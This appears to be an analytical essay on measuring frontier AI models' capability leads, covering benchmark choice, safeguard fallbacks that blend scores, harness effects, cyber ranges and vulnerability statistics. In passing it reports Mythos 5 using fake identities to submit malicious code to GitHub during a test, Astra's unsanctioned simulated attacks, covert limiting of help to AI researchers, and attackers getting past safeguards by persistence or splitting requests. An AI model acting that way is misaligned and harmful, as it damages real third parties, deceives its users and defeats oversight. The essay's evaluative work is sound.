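Anthropic's system card contained a chart of general ability based on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes benchmarks that are not public. Point Estimate reads the chart as putting Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead of the trend, but the chart includes only Anthropic's models.

Against models from all laboratories, the lead shrinks to a month or two. Point Estimate reached this result in three ways:

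| Method | Estimated index score | Months ahead | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's code and set of benchmarks | 160.35 | About 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, plus a few other tests | 161.5 | About 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion of Anthropic's index to Epoch AI's scale | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents about 26 days of progress. Choosing different benchmarks changed Mythos Preview's score by 1.15 points, or roughly a month of progress, which is as large as the lead in the first row.

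Both trends can be right, because earlier Claude models scored below OpenAI's on this index. Ramez Naam, who put Anthropic's figures on Epoch AI's scale, concluded that Claude had caught up and moved slightly ahead, without any acceleration across the industry. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the analysis was meaningful. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi accepts the comparison but still prefers to compare Claude with earlier Claude models. He argues that Mythos Preview probably has the same weaknesses that lowered those models' scores on the index, so catching up despite them is a real break in the trend.

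That is a reasonable argument about how fast Anthropic is improving, but the estimate of one to two months is the relevant one for a decision about access, because it doesn't matter which company made the public alternative. By May, Mythos Preview had lost even that lead on some tests. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 82% for Mythos Preview. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1% and Mythos Preview scored 86.9%. A small general lead weakens claims of a leap in every field, but it is no objection to Anthropic's decision, because the company restricted the model over its cyber ability.

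### Doubts about the coding scores

Mythos Preview's largest lead on any general benchmark was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, where its score of 93.9% was ten months ahead of the trend. The score was also suspiciously high, because OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems in February and found material faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the test requires a function name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

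A model that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than 50 of the faulty ones. A model may sometimes guess the name that a test expects, but it may also have seen the published solution during training.

Anthropic had an AI judge estimate the probability that the model had memorised each solution, and concluded that memorisation was not the main reason for the improvement. Point Estimate doubts the method because of its results on SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark whose designers chose code that was less likely to be in training data. The judge's median estimate was higher for Pro (42%) than for Verified (35%), so either Pro's solutions had leaked more than anybody thought or the judge's estimates are unreliable. K. Matthew Dupree, another critic, wrote a simulation in which gains that came entirely from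 memorisation passed as genuine when the detector made mistakes.

SWE-bench Pro affects the size of the gap more than Verified does. Mythos Preview did better on it than on any other high-quality benchmark, about three months ahead of the trend. Removing it lowers the second index estimate in the table by 0.9 points, or a little over three weeks. Point Estimate proposes checking more directly by giving the model only the problem description, without the code, and seeing whether it can still explain the solution.

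### Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra

Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected users in June, was a modest step up from Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete simulated attacks created by the security company Irregular, it finished 36.7% of runs. Mythos Preview finished 29.2% and the public model Claude Opus 4.8 finished 16.6%. Opus 4.8 is a useful comparison because it answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block.

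By July OpenAI had caught up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI results in which GPT-5.6 Sol got further than Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, and both nearly completed it on average. That range had separated Mythos Preview from every public model in April. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) shows both companies' models far above the earlier trend on the Cyber-ECI, though it gives no figure in months.

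Irregular's newer suite, FrontierCyber, avoids this problem for now. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes its targets as real, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days in them, some in widely used software and mobile devices. These findings show what a model can do, but they measure a gap only if other models attack the same targets with the same budget.

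The ranking of the models also depends on the field. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 on Agents' Last Exam, 13.1 points more than Fable 5. The test consists of long professional tasks in 55 fields and covers office work more than hacking.

Outsiders had the least means to measure the lead of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI rated most dangerous. OpenAI's figure of 100% on ExploitBench can't be converted into months, because a perfect score makes 1 − p zero and the logit infinite. OpenAI's newer set of 20 flaws compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. By late October, AISI's blog had only one post about Astra, which covered its unsanctioned attacks in simulations and did not compare its ability with that of other models.

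## Whether a score describes the model that users can reach

Claude Fable 5 was awkward to test because its safeguards could pass some of an evaluator's tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A score for "Fable 5" could therefore describe Fable 5 alone or a mixture of both models.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains how the switch worked. Anthropic's own apps, including its programming tool Claude Code, automatically sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and recorded the change only in a separate log. The API, which most evaluators used, refused flagged prompts instead. The evaluator could then retry the prompt on Opus 4.8 or count the task as a failure. Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model, was not sold publicly, so most evaluators had no direct way to measure the model without its safeguards.

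### Three scores from one run

Suppose the safeguards divert a share f of the tasks. Fable 5 succeeds at the rate "own" on the tasks it keeps, and the weaker model succeeds at the rate "fallback" on the diverted ones. Then

blended score = (1 − f) × own + f × fallback

If the evaluator counts every diverted task as a failure, the second term disappears and the score is (1 − f) × own. (In the formula for marginal risk, f was the share of attackers whom the safeguards let through. Here it is the share of test tasks that they divert.)

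Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail for a worked example. Vals AI is a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, and Fable 5.1 is an update that Anthropic released in September. On a test called SRE Bench, fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks, so f was 74.4%. The blended score was 22.90%, or 60 tasks. With the fallback-assisted tasks counted as failures, it was 10.69%, or 28 tasks. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (41.8%), and 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16.4%):

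0.256 × 41.8% + 0.744 × 16.4% = 22.9%

Someone could quote 41.8% to make Fable 5.1 look strong or 10.7% to make it look weak. The higher figure is the closest to a score for the model alone, but it covers only the tasks on which the safeguards did not intervene. Those tasks may be easier or harder than the others, so comparing this figure with another model's score on all 262 tasks would be a mistake.

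### What evaluators did with Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models on an index of ten tests, scored Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. This combination came first with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from any other developer. Opus 4.8 was used on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic had said that the fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures may be right, because a benchmark full of advanced science probably triggers the classifiers more often than ordinary use does.

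When so few tasks fall back to another model, the choice of score makes little difference to the ranking. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5's blended score was 53%, with 9% of tasks falling back to Opus 4.8, which scored a little under 46% on the whole test. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the diverted questions, Fable 5 scored 53.7% on the questions it answered itself, and would score 48.9% if refusals counted as failures. Fable 5 ranks first on all three scores.

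Vals AI published both the blend and the stricter score. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), it used Opus 4.8 as a fallback because the API refused so many requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity. The table gives its results for Fable 5, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports them, and for the September update. (Vals AI's own page gives 75.15% for the first blended figure.)

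| Model and test | Blended score | Diverted tasks counted as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

The overall index barely moved, but Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The safeguards must have diverted between 37.6% and 44.4% of those questions to Opus 4.8. The share was at least 37.6% because Opus 4.8's correct answers accounted for the 37.6 percentage points that Fable 5 lost, and at most 44.4% because Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly by itself. A reader who saw only the blended score of 93% would not have guessed that another model had answered about two questions in five.

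When f equals 1, the blended score includes no answers from the model it is named after. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* describes such a result on ProgramBench, a coding test, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* also gives a fallback rate of 100% there. If BestHub's ranking is correct, Fable 5 ranked first with answers from Opus 4.8.

Leaving out the refused tasks can mislead in the other direction. Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Tessl excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Counting those as zeros lowers Fable 5's score to 90.3, which would put it behind Opus 4.8 if Opus 4.8 did about as well on those 26 tasks as on the rest.

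*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing models on the tasks that Fable 5 did itself, as well as on all tasks. Its tasks come from projects that professionals had already completed, and a program checks each result against a reference or a rubric. The test scores agents, each consisting of a harness and a model. In June, the strongest combination was GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, which passed under 10% of the hardest tasks.

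For Fable 5, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a pass rate of 22.8% on the tasks it did alone, where GPT-5.5 had 23.8% and Opus 4.8 had 15.8%. The rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%, and the blended score was 22.0%. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* has the same 22.0%, in third place. The article also says that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which doesn't fit. Solving the formula for f gives

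f = (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15%

With f at 35%, the blend would have been 21.0%. Either the 35% counts something other than diverted tasks, or the pass rates cover different sets of tasks. I would rely on the pass rates and leave the refusal rate alone. (OpenAI's later comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol implies about 40 for Fable 5 on the same benchmark. One possible reason is partial credit, since the checking program can give any score from 0 to 1.)

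ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning tests, published no verified score for Fable 5 at launch because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize tests frontier models on unpublished questions and requires developers to agree to retain no data, since a leaked question could end up in a later model's training. It declined to run the test but said it would post results if it could do so without handing over the questions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores for that model in July, so the obstacle did not apply to every Anthropic model. By October, the aggregator AnotherWrapper listed Fable 5 on its *ARC-AGI-1 Verified* leaderboard, which suggests that someone had found a way to test it.

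One of Fable 5's safeguards would have made all of these methods fail. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card passage about it. When users asked for help developing frontier language models, Anthropic limited the model's effectiveness without telling them. An evaluator who can't see which tasks a safeguard has affected can't calculate f, and would record the weaker answers as the model's best. A day later, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reported that the company had apologised and would make these safeguards visible.

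### Theft, bypass and ordinary use

A score measured without safeguards is the relevant one for assessing the risks of theft and jailbreaks. Someone who stole the model's parameters could run it without any classifiers, and someone with a reliable jailbreak would get much the same ability from the public product. This score also applies to Anthropic's approved users, to the extent that Anthropic has lifted the safeguards for them. The blended score is a better guide to ordinary public use. A score that counts refusals as failures reflects what customers get when they use the API without turning on the fallback.

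The gap between the unsafeguarded and blended scores equals f multiplied by the difference between the two models' success rates on the diverted tasks, so it is small when the fallback model is nearly as good at those tasks. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarises the system card, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench fell back to Opus 4.8, yet Fable 5 trailed Mythos 5 only slightly on coding tests. If the fallback model's success rate on the diverted tasks is 10 points lower, diverting a fifth of all tasks lowers the overall score by only about 2 points. Fable 5 can therefore nearly match Mythos 5 on coding even if its safeguards often divert tasks.

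Falling back to Opus 4.8 reduces capability more in cybersecurity, since Mythos 5 finished the simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench more than twice as often as Opus 4.8. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so a customer who openly asks for help with such an attack should do little better than with Opus 4.8. But an attacker may disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. Benchmarks usually state their tasks plainly, so a refusal rate of nearly 100% on a benchmark doesn't show how often the classifiers would catch these attempts, which has to be measured with jailbreak tests.

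The blended score also averages over people who trigger the safeguards at very different rates. A lawyer may never trigger them, while a biologist may spend much of the day using Opus 4.8 at Fable 5's price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists frequent fallbacks on harmless science questions among the complaints that Claude Opus 5 addressed in July. On a coding test run by Cursor, a programming-tool company, Opus 5 scored 70% and Fable 5 scored 70.5%. Opus 5 could easily be the better model for a biologist, despite its slightly lower score.

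All these scores can also go out of date without a new model being released. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that after Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with more sensitive safeguards, the model's score on APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, fell by roughly 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss was in debugging, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The model's score on Mercor's test of professional-services work hardly changed, at 43.3% against 43.6%. So by July, Fable 5's June score for software engineering overstated what programmers could get from the product, but its June score for professional services was still accurate.

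### How the harness changes the score

Even a model with no safeguards scores differently in different harnesses. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model, by up to 15. Many gaps between rival models are smaller than that. The relative effect is larger on MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets. A leaderboard from the evaluation company Snorkel AI shows that GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the 101 tasks in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

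Some models gain more than others from the same feature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* describes a test on the card game Slay the Spire, in which saving notes to files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. In its own game benchmark, Epoch AI uses one limit on how much text a model may accumulate before the harness condenses it, but makes an exception for the Claude Fable models, the only ones it found to benefit significantly from a higher limit. Using identical settings for every model would understate what Fable can do, though it would be simpler to defend.

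The harness can change how often the safeguards act. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on SpatialBench-Verified, a biology benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. On LatchBio's biology benchmarks that did not concern biosecurity, Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern and refused more often in Claude Code. The f in the blended-score formula therefore depends on the combination of model, classifiers and harness, and an evaluator can't carry it over from one set-up to another.

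### Two scores for Astra on the same day

The best-known dispute over harnesses concerns ARC-AGI-3, in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games. Before Astra, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the score was low because the harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI ran the test with its own interface, which kept the reasoning between steps and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. It then claimed a higher score than the 30.2% Opus 5 got in ARC Prize's test.

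OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it used a standard set-up with no provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. Both points are reasonable, but a standard set-up can still favour one company. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude.

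By the time OpenAI launched Astra in September, ARC Prize was reporting two scores for it. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, both on 3 September. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, such as preserving hidden reasoning between requests.

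ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other companies' models. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2% would mix differences between the models with differences between their harnesses. The 99.9% still helps in assessing danger, because a capable attacker would use the best harness available. A developer deciding whether to restrict a model should therefore look at its score in the strongest harness that users could plausibly buy or build, and compare it with public models' scores in equally strong harnesses.

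### Services compared with single models

Hugging Face's Clem Delangue has complained that leaderboards compare services with single models. Fable 5's entry, for example, may combine two models and several classifiers, while an open-weight model's entry describes one set of parameters. OpenAI's argument about ARC-AGI-3 works as a reply, since nobody can use a bare set of parameters and customers pay for the whole service. I think the reply is right about what customers get.

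It is less convincing as a measure of the capability gap, because people can build a service around an open-weight model too. Leaderboards may also test open-weight models through faulty hosting services. Epoch AI found that GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from China, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosting companies and below 40% through others. The Decoder lists causes such as cut-off responses, settings passed on incorrectly and token limits lower than advertised. An attacker who runs the model properly on their own machines would get the higher score, so a low leaderboard score may make a restricted model's lead look larger than it is.

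Evaluators disclose more than they did in June, but they haven't agreed on a convention. Vals AI published both scores for Fable 5.1 and, for two of the tests, the number of diverted tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), the September report on the same model, still gives a blended score, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* labels the entries "Default Fallback". According to the September report, fallback models produced about 4% of output tokens. That figure can't be used in the formula, because a diverted task may use far more or far fewer tokens than average. If evaluators published how many tasks each model handled and how many of those it solved, readers could calculate all three scores.

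## Whether higher scores mean more harm

Even a score that describes the right product predicts harm only if the model would do about as well outside the test. For cyberattacks, one of the tests closest to real conditions is The Last Ones, a 32-step range at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute lists three ways its ranges are easier than a real network: nobody defends them, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

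### What a completed range shows

AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's completed runs that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The same limit applies to public models such as GPT-5.5, which also completed the range on a network without active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

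A model's failure on a range can also be misleading. The early version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, the range built around industrial systems, after getting stuck in the office network. The failure therefore showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

Defenders matter a lot in a long attack because they get many chances to notice it. Suppose they have a 5% chance of catching and stopping the intruder at each of 32 steps. A model that always finishes the undefended range would then finish about 19% of its attacks (0.95³²). With a 10% chance at each step, it would finish about 3%.

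*CyberPersistBench* (2026) measures how defences affect one part of an attack, keeping access to a computer after breaking into it. Its testers ran AI agents on the same 128 tasks with the target systems' built-in security controls off and then on. With the controls on, success rates fell by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, and the best agent succeeded on only 17 of the 128 tasks (13.3%). *AgentCyberRange* (2026) similarly describes current AI systems as far from reliable at complete attacks. Their results vary a lot from run to run, and they leave warning signs when they face defences.

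Warning signs help defenders only if someone is monitoring for them. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers ran several frontier models against a copy of their own research platform, with the same defences as the real one. Every model found problems worth fixing, and one found a route to other users' data for under £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one detected some of the more aggressive behaviour. But the agent started with an ordinary researcher's access, so this exercise also didn't test whether it could break in.

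When a model completes a cyber range, that is therefore fairly direct evidence of danger to organisations with poor security, of which there are many, but weak evidence of danger to everyone else. An attacker who doesn't care whom they hit can try thousands of networks and exploit the few they can break into.

### The surge in recorded vulnerabilities

Project Glasswing provides evidence from real software. Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 organisations using Mythos Preview was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The May count will probably grow, because some flaws enter the public record long after their discovery.

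The trouble is that spending on the search rose at the same time, through Anthropic's credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. A simple way to separate the two causes is

flaws found = search effort × flaws found per unit of effort

If effort rose by half, the yield per unit of effort rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. If effort tripled, the yield rose by only about 21%, and if effort rose to 3.6 times its earlier level, the yield did not change. Even an unchanged yield would suggest some improvement, because organisations usually find the easiest flaws first, so the yield should fall as they spend more. Nobody has published the organisations' spending, so we can't tell from the count which case is closest. Later months' counts will be no easier to interpret, because Anthropic began extending the project to about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

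A test that separates ability from effort would give an old model and a new one the same code, harness and budget. The code should contain unpublished flaws, because published ones may be in the newer model's training data. Each model would be run several times, and reviewers who didn't know which model had written a report would decide whether the flaw was real. The test would then count the distinct, confirmed flaws each model found.

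*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Mozilla's account that a search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and a search with an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. The second figure is about twelve times the first, but this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the searches covered different releases and may have involved very different amounts of work. Mythos Preview had the harder task in one respect, since Opus 4.6 went first and had the easier flaws to find.

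The security company XBOW ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on its own test and found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws, or 55% fewer when the models could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. How much that matters depends on how many flaws Opus 4.6 missed. If it missed 40 in 100, a 42% reduction would raise the number found from 60 to about 77. If it missed 80, the number found would rise from 20 to about 54.

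The other comparison is Anthropic's in-house test on open-source programs, for which Epoch AI gives newer results. Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and the public model Opus 4.8 61.5%, so Mythos Preview's rate was a quarter higher than Opus 4.8's. If that ratio applied to the 21 organisations, most of their 3.6-fold increase would have come from extra effort. But it may not apply, because causing a crash is much easier than finding a serious vulnerability, and most of the organisations' earlier searches used weaker tools than Opus 4.8.

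All of these numbers also describe flaws that defenders found. They show that an attacker with the same model could find flaws too, but a flaw does no harm if its owner repairs it before anyone exploits it.

### What the partners reported

The companies that used Mythos Preview gave more detailed accounts, but these are not independent tests, because the companies were working with Anthropic and received free credits from it.

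- Mozilla said that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports. On this account the model's advantage was speed and volume, with no new kind of flaw among the 271.
- Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team thought the rate of false alarms was better than that of human testers, according to Anthropic.
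- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. It was describing OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview.

Palo Alto credited competing models with the same gains, which counts against the claim that Mythos Preview stood alone. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, and its own security product used the public Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. The curl and AISLE results also suggest that Mythos Preview did not stand alone.

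*How good is Mythos?* left partners' statements out of its estimates on the grounds that they can't be used to compare models. The security writer Bruce Schneier went further in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejecting the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complaining that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. His rejection of Mythos's advantage goes too far, given XBOW's result, but his complaint about details is easier to defend.

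In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, checks the details that Anthropic did release. He calculates that after almost five months, Anthropic had claimed 26,153 findings and its public ledger listed 2,736 of them, 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 patches, and Garrity could not explain the mismatch. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws, which is plausible, since open-source maintainers had asked it to slow down.

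The ledger also gives reason to doubt the model's severity ratings. Among findings with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved the rating. A count of severe flaws based on the model's own ratings should probably be a third to a half lower.

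### Novices in the laboratory

Biology, unlike cybersecurity, has a randomised trial of whether AI helps people do the work. In the trial, published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a sequence of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

Those percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. The models may have had no effect on the novices' completion rate, or may have nearly doubled it. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

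In a more suggestive analysis of the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If that applied independently to three tasks in a row, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. But the range includes both no effect and a lower chance of success, and the researchers made the estimate after seeing the main results, so it is better as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

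This result gives little support for lifting biological restrictions. The participants used models about a year older than Claude Mythos 5, and later models may give better instructions or detect more of a beginner's mistakes. The trial also tested novices, while Anthropic's CB-1 threshold includes people with an undergraduate science degree, who might get further with the same advice. The result is also a problem for supporters of restriction, because high scores on biology tests had not produced a clear benefit in the laboratory. No randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared by October, so their effect on novices remains unmeasured.

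### Criminal use of public models

The best-documented large AI-assisted attack predates Mythos Preview. The security company Gambit Security reports that attackers breached at least nine Mexican government bodies and stole millions of confidential records between November 2025 and February 2026 (summarised in TechRadar's *Mythos enters the chat*). Anthropic's Claude Code generated and ran about three-quarters of the commands, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data. Both products were publicly available, and their safeguards repeatedly slowed the attack but did not stop it.

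No model had completed The Last Ones when this happened. Models that would have failed the range still helped someone break into nine organisations, because the person chose the targets and took over when the models got stuck. A range tests whether a model can carry out an attack alone, but a criminal willing to do part of the work can use a less capable model. A developer that treated a failed range as proof of safety would have missed this danger.

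Evidence from after April is thinner. Apart from the ransomware attack that Sysdig attributed to an AI agent, most of it concerns small improvements to existing crime. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found AI-enabled attacks more visible in the first half of the year but judged that most added AI to established methods. One example is PromptSpy, the first known Android malware to use generative AI, which used Google's Gemini to help it persist on different kinds of phone. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, saw little sign of malware that ran whole operations by itself.

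That could change as the tools spread. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that a few closed models are no longer the only ones that can attack a weakly defended company network from start to finish. Investigators may also miss much of the AI use in attacks, because attackers have no reason to disclose which model they used, and those who run an open-weight model leave no account for a developer to inspect.

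A model can cause some harm without a criminal using it. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that, during an AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a real site where programmers share their work. Anthropic called the behaviour severe. The model was restricted, and its users in this case were government testers.

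### Whether attacks rose

If public models were making attackers much more effective, records of exploited vulnerabilities should eventually show it. Several organisations keep such records, and their totals for the first half of 2026 differ enormously.

| List | Exploited flaws, first half of 2026 | Reported change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VulnCheck, from Garrity | 495 | Up 10% on the previous half-year |
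| Flashpoint | 239 | Not given |
| Recorded Future | 215 | Up 34% on the first half of 2025 |
| US government, from Flashpoint | 82 | Not given |

The two extremes in the table come from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) and the US government's list, as cited in Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. Because the lists differ by a factor of six, only changes within one list are of much use, and even those may reflect better detection.

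In Garrity's figures, discovery appears to have grown much faster than attacks. Published vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while exploited ones rose by 10%. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. But the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, as one would expect if AI helped attackers build exploits faster.

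Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. They had exploited one of the 126 published vulnerabilities that came from Anthropic's findings. He concludes that the impact of AI-assisted discovery has been "real but modest". For now, he expects giving defenders more advanced models to help them strengthen software more than it helps attackers find flaws first.

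The 1.3% is weak evidence for that comparison. Flaws are listed as AI discoveries when the person reporting them credits the AI, as researchers do. A criminal who used a model to find a flaw and then attacked with it wouldn't report that, so the flaw would appear among the exploited ones with no mention of AI. The figure therefore shows what happened to flaws that defenders reported, but very little about how attackers use the same models.

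Half-year totals could also hide a jump in exploitation that followed the newest models' release. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for only about two months by the end of June, and Claude Fable 5 for about three days before Anthropic took it offline. VulnCheck counted about 450 exploited flaws in the previous half-year, or 75 a month, and its total then rose by 10%. If the rate had stayed at 75 from January to April, May and June would have had about 98 a month, 30% more than before. Recorded Future reports that its own count rose by an average of seven a month from January to June, against an overall average of 36 a month. That is a steep climb, but the average doesn't show whether it began before April.

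Attacks were also rising before any of these models existed. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws under confirmed attack in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The 34% rise on Recorded Future's list therefore does not suggest that the trend changed, although the two companies count different things. A quarter of the flaws on that list dated from before 2025, and attackers who can still get in through old flaws have less use for a model that finds new ones.

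These lists count exploited flaws rather than victims. One flaw may affect a single company or ten thousand, so the damage could grow while the total stayed flat. Supporters of restriction can also argue that a quiet first half of 2026 is what we should expect if restriction worked, since few people could use Mythos Preview. That explanation works less well for GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy, but GPT-5.5 was much weaker at building exploits against defended software. The counts for the second half of 2026 will be a better test because they will include months when the public could use Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, though only with safeguards in place.

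## How long a capability gap lasts and what restriction gains

Restricting a model prevents harm only until attackers can get a comparable model some other way. Claude Mythos Preview had three possible replacements, which could become available at different times: a rival's public model, Anthropic's own release with safeguards, and an open-weight model that anyone could download.

### Three clocks

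The capability gap was shortest when measured against a rival company's models. Epoch AI dates the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 was much weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits against defended software. For an attacker who needed that skill, the gap lasted until about July, when GPT-5.6 Sol had caught up.

Anthropic itself decided when to widen access, and it put Fable 5 on sale after nine weeks with safety classifiers. If the classifiers worked perfectly, this would be the ideal way to end a restriction, because the defenders who had been excluded would get the model and attackers would not. In practice, the classifiers will let some attackers through and block some defenders' work.

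The third way to measure the gap is the time until somebody publishes an open-weight model of the same ability. Nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it, and AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". The safeguards that come with these models are also weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. An attacker who wants to avoid classifiers and provider monitoring has to wait for an open-weight model, so most of the argument about how much time a restriction gains concerns these models.

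### How researchers compute a lag

The usual calculation looks backwards. Take an open-weight model released on date D with score S, and let T be the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. Then

lag = D − T

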